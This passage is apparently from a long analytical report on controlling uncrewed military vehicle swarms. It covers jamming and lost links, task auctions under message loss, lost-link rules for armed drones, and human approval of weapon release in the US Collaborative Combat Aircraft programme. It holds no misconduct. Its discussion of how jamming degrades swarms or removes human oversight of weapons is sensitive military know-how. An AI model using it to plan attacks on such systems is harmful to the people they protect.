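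Losing a vehicle can cause difficulty if it was also relaying messages. When the radio links form a line, A–B–C, the loss of B cuts A off from C. This does no harm if A and C would choose different areas anyway, but in a larger group the two halves could start duplicating each other's work. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026), a review, warns that losing a relay can split a swarm this way. One remedy it describes is to use high-flying, long-endurance aircraft as relays, although an enemy would then have good reason to attack those aircraft first.

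A planner also has to judge whether a silent B has crashed or is still searching area 1 with a broken radio. If the planner moves A to area 1, the total is 15 in either case, because an area covered twice counts once. If it leaves A in area 2, the total is 20 if B is still searching and 11 if B has crashed. If *p* is the probability that B has crashed, leaving A in area 2 gives an average total of 20 − 9*p*, so moving A is better only if *p* is above 5/9, or about 56%. A planner that moved A after every short silence would lower its average total.

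### Losing a link

If B flies normally but stops receiving messages from the other vehicles before the auction, it bids 9 for area 1, misses A's bid of 10, and flies there. A also goes to area 1 and C goes to area 3, so no vehicle searches area 2. The total is 15, the same as if B had crashed. A central planner would still achieve 20 if it could reach all three vehicles, because its orders do not depend on communication between vehicles. If the enemy jams only the links to the planner, the planner cannot change the vehicles' orders, but the auction works as before.

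Distributed control depends on the links between vehicles, and central control on the links to the planner. The links between vehicles are often harder to jam because they are shorter. In open air, radio signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so with the same transmitter and similar antennas, a vehicle 1 km away receives a signal 2,500 times as strong as a headquarters 50 km away does. This advantage disappears if the planner is on one of the vehicles, since its links are then equally short. Vehicles that follow a script or react only to what they see need no links.

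### Auctions when messages go missing

Real links usually lose only some messages. Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge (2020) compared six auctions at every level of communication from perfect to none, in simulation and with real quadcopters, in *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments*. One robot acts as auctioneer, so these auctions depend on links to that robot much as central planning depends on links to the planner. Many auctions performed about equally well with perfect communication but deteriorated in different ways as it got worse, and none was best at every level. Repeating the names of earlier winners in later rounds was an easy way to improve multi-round auctions.

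The auctioneer visits a location itself if no robot confirms that it has accepted the job. When a robot receives the job but its confirmation is lost, both of them go. If each message has a probability *q* of being lost and neither message is repeated, this happens for a fraction *q*(1 − *q*) of jobs. That fraction is 9% when a tenth of messages are lost and 25% when half are lost. It falls back to 9% when nine-tenths are lost, because few jobs then reach a robot and the auctioneer visits most locations alone.

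In auctions without an auctioneer, the robots may fail to agree. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* simulated four robots dividing ten targets among themselves before moving, and counted how often they settled on a complete division that stayed the same. It ran 100 trials per method, each limited to 500 rounds of messages.

| How the robots divide the targets | Stable, perfect links | Stable, half of messages lost |
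|---|---|---|
| Bundle auction | 98 | 9 |
| Trading targets by their effect on each route | 70 | 3 |
| Evolving and exchanging plans for the whole team | 100 | 4 |
| Predicting the others' choices, then checking them by message | 100 | 100 |
| Each robot solves the whole assignment itself | 100 | 100 |

The last method sent no messages about the division in this test, so losing messages could not affect it. Every robot began with the same correct list of targets and starting positions and ran the same calculation. A, B and C could do the same if each carried all nine scores. Each could then find the best division and fly to its own area without sending messages, for a total of 20. This works only while the shared data remain correct. If B crashed without the others noticing, A would stay in area 2 and the total would be 11, as with the script.

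Message loss did much less damage once the robots were moving, because they could keep revising their choices. The researchers ran 500 ten-target missions under each of 25 communication conditions. With half the messages lost, the method that evolves team plans had almost never reached a stable division before the robots set off, yet it finished fastest in most of the impaired conditions. Its longest robot route rose 11%, from an average of 21.9 steps with perfect links to 24.4 when 40% of messages were lost. The simple auction that A, B and C use did almost as well, averaging 26.0 steps over all the impaired conditions, compared with 24.5 for the best method.

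Some of the extra travel came from robots visiting targets that another robot had already reached. When the methods were set to keep total travel low, the best one wasted 1.2 visits per mission and the worst wasted 3.4. The simulation always delivered the messages that kept the robots from colliding, so it was easier than a real mission in that respect.

Losing messages does more harm when robots plan further ahead. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, varied how many targets each robot could reserve in a bundle auction, using 300 ten-target missions. With perfect links, the team travelled 81 steps in total when each robot reserved one target at a time and 66 when it could reserve up to twelve. Losing a quarter of the messages raised these totals by 20% and 65%, to about 97 and 108 steps, which made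 the longer reservations the worse choice. Lott and Honary suggest that robots kept out-of-date claims because the correcting messages never arrived. Of the settings they tried, two targets at a time worked best under this loss. A team that expects jamming would do well to choose its settings under jamming, since those that work best on a clear channel may perform poorly when messages are lost.

### Central and local control over the same poor link

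Few experiments compare central and distributed control under the same loss of communication. In work by Hu and colleagues, a central scheduler performed better than self-selecting drones when a random tenth of the fleet was unreachable, but the scheduler itself never went offline.

*Hybrid Centralized–Distributed Control for Lifelong MAPF over Wireless Connections* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. MAPF, or multi-agent path finding, is the problem of routing many robots without collisions. The researchers simulated 32 to 256 robots on four kinds of map and counted the deliveries completed in 128 steps. Each robot carried its own trained policy, and a central computer could send corrections to some of the robots. The researchers varied, from none to all, the share of robots that had a channel from the centre at each step. They compared this system with a central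 path planner that took over connected robots near a conflict, while unconnected robots followed precalculated routes.

On every map, the robots completed more deliveries as more of them had a channel, so central information helped even when only some robots had one. Each additional channel tended to help less, and deliveries often levelled off once between half and three-quarters of the robots had one. Cao and colleagues report that their hybrid matched or beat the central path planner at the same bandwidth and never did worse than purely local control.

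This is good evidence for combining the two, but the central method also had a local fallback, so the comparison does not show how badly a planner fails when its vehicles have none. The simulation assumed that nearby robots could exchange data without loss, which a jammer close to the group would prevent.

*Shepherd Grid Strategy* (2025) reports a larger difference for interceptors that chase hostile drones. When 20 to 40% of messages were lost, interceptors that coordinated as a pack succeeded in 85 to 90% of missions, compared with 45 to 50% for "traditional pursuit methods". These results are at least 35 percentage points apart, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the pack led by 20 to 25 points at every level of communication tested. The paper attributes the weaker result to a reliance on continuous coordination. Such coordination need not involve a central planner,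 so the result provides little evidence about which architecture to choose.

### CODE, 2018–2020

DARPA flight-tested the loss of communications in CODE, its programme for aircraft that collaborate under one human supervisor. In November 2018 it announced the results of a three-week test series at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. A human mission commander set the objectives. The aircraft then looked for targets, some of which appeared only during the flight, and made mock attacks on them while facing simulated air defences, in scenarios without communications or GPS. DARPA said that when communications failed, the aircraft kept to the intent of the mission plan and continued without live human direction.

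A final demonstration in early 2019 used six real aircraft and up to 14 simulated ones. DARPA closed the programme that year and passed the software to the US Navy's aviation command. In December 2020, the manufacturer General Atomics announced that the software had flown its jet-powered Avenger drone for more than two hours.

The tests, now about eight years old, showed that a small group could reorganise itself in the air after losing contact with its commander, which none of the simulations above can establish. In its announcements, DARPA gave no success rates and no comparison with the same mission under a script or a central planner. It also did not say who, if anyone, approved the mock attacks on newly discovered targets while the link was down. CODE aircraft normally recommended an action and waited for the supervisor's answer, so losing the link matters most when they need that approval.

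### What a cut-off vehicle should do

Designers therefore have to decide before launch what a vehicle does when it loses contact. Under most lost-link rules, it returns, holds its position, or continues its last task. Suppose a central planner has ordered B to area 1, and B loses all its links on the way.

If B's rule is to return, it leaves area 1 unsearched. The planner can move A there at once and achieve 15 without guessing what B's silence means, because area 1 is empty whether B has crashed or is flying home. A known rule helps the rest of the group even when the vehicle itself contributes nothing. But an enemy with a strong enough jammer can send a whole force home without shooting anything down. An armed B would also bring a live weapon back over its own side's troops, perhaps with unreliable navigation if the enemy is jamming GPS too. A weapon built for a one-way flight cannot return,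 so it needs a safe place to come down, such as the fail-safe location the first two Golden Horde bombs flew to.

Holding suits short interruptions. B circles until the link comes back, then resumes its task. It is easy to shoot down while it circles, and it needs a second rule for when its battery runs low. If B is armed and a person must approve each shot, it cannot attack anything new while it waits. This keeps the decision to fire with people, but the enemy may capture the weapon if B comes down in enemy-held territory.

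For a search, continuing is usually best. B covers area 1 as planned and the total stays at 20, although B may have to land before anyone sees what it found. If B is armed, the consequences depend on its last order. If an operator had approved a specific target, B attacks it much as a fire-and-forget missile would. But B may arrive many minutes later, when the target has moved or civilians have come near it, and an order to abort cannot reach B. If the order was to attack anything of a certain type within an area while a supervisor watched, the supervisor can no longer stop an attack once the link is lost. The weapon then goes from having a human on the loop to having a human out of the loop without anyone deciding on the change.

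The vehicle and its weapon can follow different rules. B could keep searching with its weapon locked, or treat an approval as valid for only two minutes. A short limit protects people who come near the target later, but it makes jamming more effective because the enemy can cancel the attack by interrupting the link for two minutes.

### Architectures that switch

A group could also change its architecture when its links change. Scharre suggested this in 2015, and *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) works out what it would involve. (Biologists call a behaviour "facultative" if an animal uses it only when conditions call for it.) In this design, a central planner runs the group while conditions are good. A vehicle or a region switches to local coordination when central control becomes impractical or too risky there, for instance because the planner is overloaded, the radio link is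 failing, or transmissions would reveal the group's position.

The rule for returning to central control differs from the rule for leaving it, so that the group does not keep switching back and forth. For example, vehicles might switch to local control when they lose 40% of their messages, and return only when losses have stayed below 10% for a minute. The planner can order the return if it was only overloaded. If the link was broken, the vehicles must themselves determine when it is good enough again. If an enemy may have taken over the planner, they also need a way to verify that it can be trusted.

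Switching from the planner to the auction is risky because the vehicles do not all switch at the same moment. Suppose the planner has sent A to area 2 and B to area 1. A loses contact, switches to the auction and bids 10 for area 1. B is still following the planner and does not bid, so A wins area 1 and flies there. The total drops from 20 to 15, although no vehicle has been lost and B's links are fine. Zhou and Hunt call this period a "window of vulnerability" and list it among the unsolved problems. Another unsolved problem is that the vehicles' records of where they are and what they have done diverge while they work alone, so the planner needs longer to merge them after a long separation.

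Zhou and Hunt tested their switching rule only in simulation, with an overloaded planner and no lost links. The planner's computing times and costs were random values based on earlier runs of real planning software. As the load grew, the rule switched from an optimal planner to a rougher one and then to local control. It reversed these steps as the load fell, without switching rapidly back and forth.

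The hybrid that Cao and colleagues simulated avoids a group-wide switch. Each robot always has its own next move ready and uses a correction from the centre if one arrives in time. Robots with and without central help therefore work side by side at every step, and the measured results include any confusion this causes. For a group whose links are likely to come and go, this seems a safer starting point than a switch that all the robots have to make together.

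*Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation* (Sadik, Ashfaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model to choose the control architecture for drones in disaster response. The model selects central control, hierarchical control through lead drones, or "holonic" control, in which drones form nested, partly independent groups. The choice depends on the task, the number of drones, the quality of communication and the risk of failures. The model generally selects central control for small groups with good links and holonic control for large groups with poor ones.

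The proposal has been tested only in simulation, and the simulation covered battery drain but not lost links. Each drone used 10 units of energy per round for flying and its task, plus an amount for communication that depended on the architecture. With *n* drones, communication used 5*n* units per drone under central control, 3√*n* under hierarchical control and 1 under holonic control. For 50 drones, the total per drone was therefore 260, 31 and 11 units respectively. Two drones joined in each round, and drones with empty batteries dropped out. The central group never grew beyond 20 drones and the hierarchical group stopped at 58, while the holonic group reached 128 and the adaptive group 126.

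These results follow almost directly from the energy formulas. The adaptive group's real advantage was that it could communicate from the start, whereas Sadik and colleagues assumed that hierarchical control needed at least 14 drones and holonic control at least 42. A rule based on those two thresholds could have produced the same choices without a language model. The paper does not specify which language model would be used, and it leaves trials with real hardware to future work.

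The design also has a weakness that the simulation could not reveal. The language model runs at the control centre and sends its choice to the drones over the same network whose failure is supposed to prompt the switch to holonic control. If an enemy suddenly jams that network, the order to switch will not arrive. Zhou and Hunt's design has a similar gap, since they assume that the planner is still present to start the change. Each drone would need its own timer and rule for what to do when messages stop.

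## Crewed aircraft directing uncrewed aircraft

Short radio links are harder to jam, which is one reason to put the person directing an uncrewed aircraft in a crewed aircraft nearby. However, a fighter pilot cannot also steer a second aircraft, so the uncrewed aircraft has to carry out fairly general orders by itself. The US Air Force is building its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) on this principle. The first two types are the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril, both jets that can carry air-to-air missiles.

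### From an order to a manoeuvre

Suppose the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat stealth fighter, wants an uncrewed jet to guard the airspace to the east. The order could pass through these steps:

1. The pilot draws a box on a tablet, selects "patrol", and adds an end time and a line that the jet must not cross.
2. A data link carries the order, and the jet confirms receipt.
3. Mission autonomy, the onboard software for tactics, turns the order into a plan. It chooses a course through the box, times the turns, points the radar, and requests a heading, height and speed.
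4. Flight software moves the control surfaces and sets the engine to follow those requests, within the limits of what the aircraft can safely do.
5. The jet reports that it has started, finished or cannot comply, and sends the pilot anything its radar has found.

The lower levels of control have to run much faster than the upper ones. Flight software typically makes dozens of corrections a second, while a pilot might send one order every few minutes. Nobody could keep an uncrewed jet stable in a turn over a link with a two-second delay.

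Information about the aircraft's limits also has to travel up the chain. In a level turn, the radius is

*r* = *v*² / (*g* √(*n*² − 1))

where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *n* is the lift divided by the aircraft's weight. At 250 m/s, the radius is about 920 m when *n* is 7 and 1,300 m when *n* is 5. Suppose mission autonomy plans the tighter turn, but the flight software allows only 5 because the jet is carrying a missile. A half-turn then comes out about 760 m wider than planned. The aircraft is safe, but it may cross the pilot's line unless mission autonomy knew about the limit.

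The flight software can also get the aircraft's physical properties wrong. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, without injuring anyone. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that General Atomics traced the crash to the autopilot's miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Better tactical software would not have corrected this error. According to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said that the fault came from a new autopilot developed for the prototype. General Atomics changed the software and resumed flying.

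### What A-GRA standardises

The U.S. Air Force wants to buy the two layers of software separately, so it owns the standard that defines the interface between them, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of Air Force briefing slides, has the aircraft's manufacturer supply "flight autonomy" for the primary flight functions and a separate company supply mission autonomy for the tactical ones. In the patrol example, the interface would have to carry the requested heading one way and the turn limit the other.

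The standard also includes reference code. A consortium that includes the Air Force created a development kit that software companies use to write particular behaviours, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The aircraft manufacturers remain responsible for making the two layers work together on their own jets.

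The separation lets the Air Force replace the tactical software without buying new aircraft. The Air Force's slogan is "Mission Autonomy Sold Separately". When it ordered the first production aircraft in June 2026, six other companies had yet to compete to supply the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*).

The separation also changes what a pilot can expect from the jet. In *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, which announced the standard's public release, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center promises rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". Programmers could therefore change the jets' tactics soon after an enemy learned to predict them. But airworthiness means only that an aircraft can fly safely. An airworthy jet can still misinterpret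 an order, and after an update the order "patrol" might produce a different manoeuvre from the one the pilot saw last week.

Separating the layers also limits the effects of some faults. If mission autonomy requests a turn that would overstress the wings, the flight software can reject it, but it can reject an otherwise safe course into the wrong country's airspace only if someone has set the border as a limit.

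A shared message format doesn't guarantee that programs will interpret an order the same way either. Two programs could both accept the patrol order, yet one might turn back at the edge of the box while the other kept going to hold a contact on radar. The pilot would need to know which program was running, and that may change during a flight. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the standard's official page, summarises a flight in which a YFQ-44A switched in the air from Shield AI's Hivemind software to Anduril's own Lattice.

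Human-machine interfaces are also becoming easier to replace. An official quoted by Military Embedded Systems said that swapping one for another had once taken four months and now took under five hours. Those figures describe laboratory work and don't include the time pilots need to learn a new display.

### The flights of 2026

In February 2026, the Air Force announced that it had put A-GRA on both types of aircraft. Collins Aerospace supplied the mission autonomy for the YFQ-42A, and Shield AI for the YFQ-44A. According to the Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, both companies had started semi-autonomous flight tests.

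The Collins flight is the better documented of the two. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* relays General Atomics' account. Autonomy mode was switched on from a ground station console, and a human operator sent mission-level commands to the jet, which flew for more than four hours. The announcement about Shield AI seems to have been premature. In late February, AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026) reported that Anduril and Shield AI had not flown together as of the previous week. If so, the flight that switched from Hivemind to Lattice came later.

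F-22 pilots practised with a substitute, the older MQ-20 Avenger drone. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct one over the Nevada range, through new data-link radios installed in both aircraft. In February 2026, AviationPros reports, an F-22 pilot ordered an MQ-20 to move its waypoints, fly combat patrols and carry out "threat engagement tasks" in a mock mission.

The F-22 is difficult to pair with an uncrewed jet. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* notes that the fighter's communications are older than the F-35's, and that it operates under very strict limits on radio and sensor emissions to avoid detection. Even a short link to a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) may reveal the F-22. The Air Force still chose it as the first crewed aircraft to work with CCAs. The first generation of CCAs is meant mainly for air-to-air combat,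 which is also the F-22's speciality.

An F-22 pilot directed an actual CCA for the first time in October 2026. The pilot sent high-level directives to a single YFQ-44A, and its onboard software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time, ExecutiveGov reports. The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or tasks the YFQ-44A performed, or which autonomy software it used, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

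The flight is good evidence that a fighter pilot can give a CCA a tactical order in the air and that the CCA can act on it. It involved only one uncrewed aircraft, so it could not show how several would divide the work. The combat was simulated, and the published accounts leave out how many orders the pilot gave and whether the CCA misinterpreted any. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists electronic interference and interrupted communications among the conditions the Air Force still has to test, and the choice of architecture matters most under these two conditions.

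By then the Air Force had already awarded the first production contracts, to Anduril and General Atomics in June 2026. It plans to have 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all, and it requested $996.5 million for fiscal 2027 to buy them. A third type, Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A, had made its first fully autonomous flight by early October (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*).

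Ordering aircraft before anyone has shown publicly that one pilot can direct several of them is risky. A-GRA reduces that risk because the Air Force can keep improving the tactical software after it has bought the jets. Problems with the F-22's radio or the limits of its pilot's attention would be harder to fix. Both CCA types were due to take part in the military exercise Emerald Flag in December 2026.

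### Who decides to fire

In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. An Air Force spokesperson told Stassis (2026) that the missile was inert and the target was virtual (*Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). In November, a YFQ-42A launched the same type of missile from its internal weapons bay, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

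The U.S. Air Force says that its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator" (*Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, 2026). In the same statement, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

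The two statements are compatible if a person decides to fire at a particular target and the jet does the rest. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* describes the July test this way. Anduril's software found the target and calculated an intercept course, a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and the computer handled the release. But the Air Force's statement does not define "pilot-defined parameters", which could also mean that a pilot approves a type of target in an area for ten minutes. That would leave much more to the software.

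The statement also includes a promise that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". Nobody can guarantee this if an enemy can jam the aircraft's radio link. Taken literally, the rule would have to bar a CCA that has lost its link from firing at anything a person had not already approved.

The design is therefore hierarchical. People give the uncrewed jet its tasks during the mission, onboard software determines how to carry them out, and a person authorises each weapon release. In Scharre's terms, the F-22 pilot is a squad leader. The uncrewed jet adapts its own flight to conditions, but the published accounts don't describe CCAs bidding for tasks or agreeing on a plan among themselves. If an enemy shoots down the F-22, the hierarchy needs a rule that either transfers its uncrewed jets to another crew or has them follow one of the lost-link rules.

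### Three ways to share the initiative

A pilot's order does not specify what the jet should do when something unexpected happens. Suppose that during the patrol the jet's radar detects an unidentified aircraft outside the box. Investigating would take twelve minutes and leave the box unguarded. The pilot will be busy with another contact for the next 90 seconds. The pilot knows that a friendly tanker is due on that route, but the jet does not have this information.

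Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2024) discuss three ways to share the initiative between people and machines: levels of automation, mixed initiative and coactive design.

Levels of automation go back to a ten-point scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. At level 5 it suggests an action and waits for approval, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a set time. Suppose an uncrewed jet patrolling an assigned area messages its pilot about investigating an unidentified aircraft, and the pilot takes 90 seconds to answer. The aircraft is a tanker flying at 200 m/s. At level 5, the jet stays in its area until the pilot answers, and the tanker flies 18 km in that time, which does no harm. At level 6 with a 15-second limit, the jet leaves before the pilot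 has looked at the message. Level 6 might be the better setting if the aircraft were hostile, but designers have to choose the level without knowing which case will arise.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out could each have their own level of automation. An uncrewed aircraft could then track a contact automatically but still need permission to leave its assigned area.

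With mixed initiative, control of a decision can pass back and forth between the pilot and the uncrewed jet during the mission. The jet's software might infer from the F-22's hard manoeuvring that the pilot is busy. It would then watch the contact from inside the box and wait to send its query until the manoeuvring stopped. If the contact turned towards the F-22 in the meantime, the jet could fly out to meet it on its own initiative, and the pilot could still recall the jet.

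This is more flexible than a fixed level, but the pilot and the software must both know which of them is making the decision at any moment. Otherwise the pilot may send a second jet to investigate just as the first one leaves, or each may wait for the other. The software can also misjudge how busy the pilot is, because the pilot may be flying straight and level while working on something difficult.

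Coactive design, which Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues set out in 2014, begins with what the pilot and the uncrewed aircraft need from each other. Each should be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and influence its actions. Designers go through the task step by step to work out what the two must exchange.

| Step | From the jet | From the pilot | What the link must carry |
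|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the contact | Radar track | – | The track, to the cockpit |
| Identify it | Speed and course | The tanker's schedule | The label "friendly", to the jet |
| Decide whether to leave | Fuel state and the twelve-minute estimate | How much the box matters | The jet's intention, before it acts |
| Continue the patrol | Its next course | Any change to the box | Confirmation from the jet |

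The analysis suggests a display that overlays the track on the tanker's expected route. The pilot can then identify the contact with a glance and a tap, and the jet stays where it is. The other two approaches focus on who should decide, but in this case only the pilot had the missing fact.

The example suits coactive design for that reason, and also because the link works. If the F-22 must stay silent or an enemy is jamming it, neither the track nor the label gets through, and the uncrewed jet needs a rule it can follow alone. Coactive design is also harder for designers, who have to anticipate which facts each side will be missing.

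In published accounts of the CCA flights, the level of automation appears to vary by function. The uncrewed jet works out its own manoeuvres after receiving an order, but a person must approve a shot. The accounts don't cover whether the jet can suggest an action or request input from the pilot.

### Other ways to divide the decisions

In December 2025, Boeing and the Royal Australian Air Force announced a test in which three aircraft took off from separate locations and carried out an attack together. An F/A-18F fighter found and tracked the target. An operator aboard an E-7A, a radar aircraft with a crew of mission specialists, took custody of an uncrewed MQ-28 and later authorised it to engage. The MQ-28 moved into position and destroyed a fighter-class target drone with an AIM-120. Boeing (2025) is the manufacturer's account of its own aircraft. The test was harder in one respect than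 the American flight of October 2026, because the MQ-28 hit a real flying target.

Giving the authority to the E-7A relieved the fighter crew of supervising the MQ-28, but it also made the attack depend on links among three aircraft. Losing the E-7A would have removed the person who could approve the shot. As in the American test, there was only one uncrewed aircraft, so the hierarchy involved no coordination among uncrewed aircraft.

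Airbus (2026) describes a European example of uncrewed aircraft coordinating with each other. On a surveillance mission in October 2024, two drones from the Czech company Primoco exchanged data and flew a synchronised pattern under human supervision. Airbus contrasts this with pre-programmed routines but does not say whether the drones negotiated, followed a leader or reacted to each other. Because it was a surveillance flight, nobody had to decide whether to fire.

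Unlike the Air Force, Airbus bundles flight autonomy, mission autonomy and teaming together as MARS Autonomy, which it describes in *Autonomy meets intelligent teamwork*. One supplier can test all three together, which may prevent mismatches between the layers like the one over the turn limit, but a customer may find it harder to replace only the tactics software. The bundle isn't tied to an Airbus airframe, however, since the first product, due by 2029, combines Airbus's mission system with the American-built XQ-58A Valkyrie.

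### The load on the pilot

All these designs depend on the pilot having enough attention left to fly and fight while directing an uncrewed jet. Tom's Hardware argues that fighter pilots are already so busy with sensors, threats and weapons that also flying a drone by hand would be nearly impossible. The claim is plausible, but neither the article nor the published accounts of the October flight include measurements of pilot workload.

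In the Australian test, the MQ-28's missile shot took four human commands, according to FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input*. This suggests that the crews did little steering, but giving commands is only part of the work. If each command takes ten seconds, four take 40 seconds. Checking on the aircraft for three seconds in every 30 would take another 120 seconds over a 20-minute mission, and longer if the person did not trust the software.

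Researchers usually measure workload with questionnaires such as NASA's Task Load Index, on which pilots rate six things, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They can also give pilots a second task and measure how much worse they do at it as their workload rises. A useful test would have the same pilots fly the same mission with no uncrewed jets, then one, then two, and compare their ratings, their errors and how well they fought. It should include a failure, since a jet that reports "unable to comply" may need the most attention when the pilot is already busiest.

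The Air Force is trying to reduce that kind of interruption. Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* reports that it has brought in Merlin Labs to work on contingency management within A-GRA, so that an aircraft can detect a fault, recover from it and adapt to a changed mission with less help from its operator. Each fault the jet handles alone saves the pilot work at that moment, but the pilot still has to find out afterwards what the jet did, because it may now have less fuel, a weaker radar or a different route from the one on the display.

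## How many vehicles one person can supervise

A fighter pilot can give an uncrewed jet only the attention that flying leaves over. An operator on the ground has no aircraft to fly, but still has to divide attention among all the vehicles. Two quantities give a first estimate of how many one person can manage. Neglect time is how long a vehicle keeps working well with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to put it back to work. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich combined the two in 2003 into a measure called fan-out:

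fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each vehicle works well for 4 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to eight others while one works, so the fan-out is nine. With 12 vehicles, a full round takes 6 minutes. Each vehicle spends 4.5 minutes working or receiving attention and waits for the other 90 seconds, a quarter of its time. The 12 vehicles therefore achieve only as much as nine that never wait, so the last three are useful only as spares.

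The formula assumes that vehicles need help one after another at even intervals, but real requests bunch together. If both times vary at random around the same averages, as queueing models usually assume, each of nine vehicles waits an average of almost a minute per round, even though the operator is idle 17% of the time. Switching between vehicles also takes time. If the operator needs 10 seconds to recall what a vehicle was doing, the interaction time rises to 40 seconds and the fan-out drops to seven.

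The operator may also not know that a vehicle needs help. Tuzov and colleagues' software wrongly reported that a robot had arrived. A vehicle in that situation could wait for help for the rest of the mission, even if the operator were supervising few others.

The times in this example are invented, but the answer is realistic. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots. Operators could not supervise more than a few aircraft without automatic path planning and obstacle avoidance.

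### Commanding the group as one unit

An operator can get past this limit by giving one order to many vehicles. If an order to a group of ten vehicles also takes 30 seconds and keeps them busy for 4 minutes, the fan-out of nine applies to groups, and the operator can manage 90 vehicles.

Command complexity is researchers' term for how an operator's effort grows with the number of vehicles. If the operator gives separate orders to independent vehicles, the effort grows in proportion to their number. It can grow faster if the operator has to coordinate the vehicles by hand. Taranta and colleagues give the example of two vehicles pushing the corners of a box, where the operator must keep switching between them to keep the box straight. If the operator gives a single order to the whole group, the effort hardly grows.

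However, this applies only to the orders. Suppose each of 100 vehicles needs individual help for 30 seconds once every 50 minutes. Helping them all takes the full 50 minutes, so the operator has no time left to command the group. In a large group, how often vehicles need help can matter more than how quickly the operator can give orders.

The number of vehicles one person can supervise also depends on how the group handles a loss. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, concludes that whether a swarm is one agent or many depends on the context. Its example is a group of drones that maps a large area, with a segment for each drone. If one drops out and the others take over its segment, the group behaves like a single agent. If they don't, the operator has to notice the gap in the map and send another drone, which means supervising individual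 vehicles again.

### OFFSET, 2017–2021

The main field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that began in 2017 and held its sixth and last field exercise in November 2021. It aimed to let small infantry units use up to 250 small air and ground robots in cities. Two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, built complete systems. Taranta and colleagues, from the Northrop Grumman team, write that their system had to support at least 250 vehicles, but that no official field experiment reached that number, for logistical rather than technological reasons.

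In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied their own team, the Raytheon BBN team, during the last exercise at Fort Campbell. The vehicles searched a mock town for printed tags that stood for hostile people, explosives, intelligence and a high-value target. A "swarm commander" in a virtual-reality headset launched a prepared mission plan and then called tactics, such as surveying a building. A central dispatcher chose suitable nearby vehicles unless the commander named particular ones. In the terms used earlier, the commander called plays and a central planner filled the roles.

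The study had two participants, both of whom had helped develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Software used these readings to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. The researchers also asked for ratings of workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes. They collected data in twelve shifts. Rain forced four of these into a hotel conference room, with only simulated vehicles.

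Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a mixed group of 100 robots. Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range. This is encouraging, but the percentage is only approximate. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average visual workload from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft, although one commander considered vision the largest part of the job. The noise meter also failed during every shift. Stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload, so the errors do not all bias the results in the same direction.

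The figure of 100 also needs qualifying. On 16 November, when DARPA invited visitors, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles during a two-hour shift, including simulated ones added after the visitors left. In the first 35 minutes, the commander deployed 74 real vehicles, many of them more than once, and 16% of the workload estimates showed overload. The share then fell to 5%. Two days later, the team put 140 real vehicles in the launch area, but two commanders shared that shift. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* (2024) says the project deployed up to 250 vehicles simultaneously, which is more than the paper's tables show for any shift.

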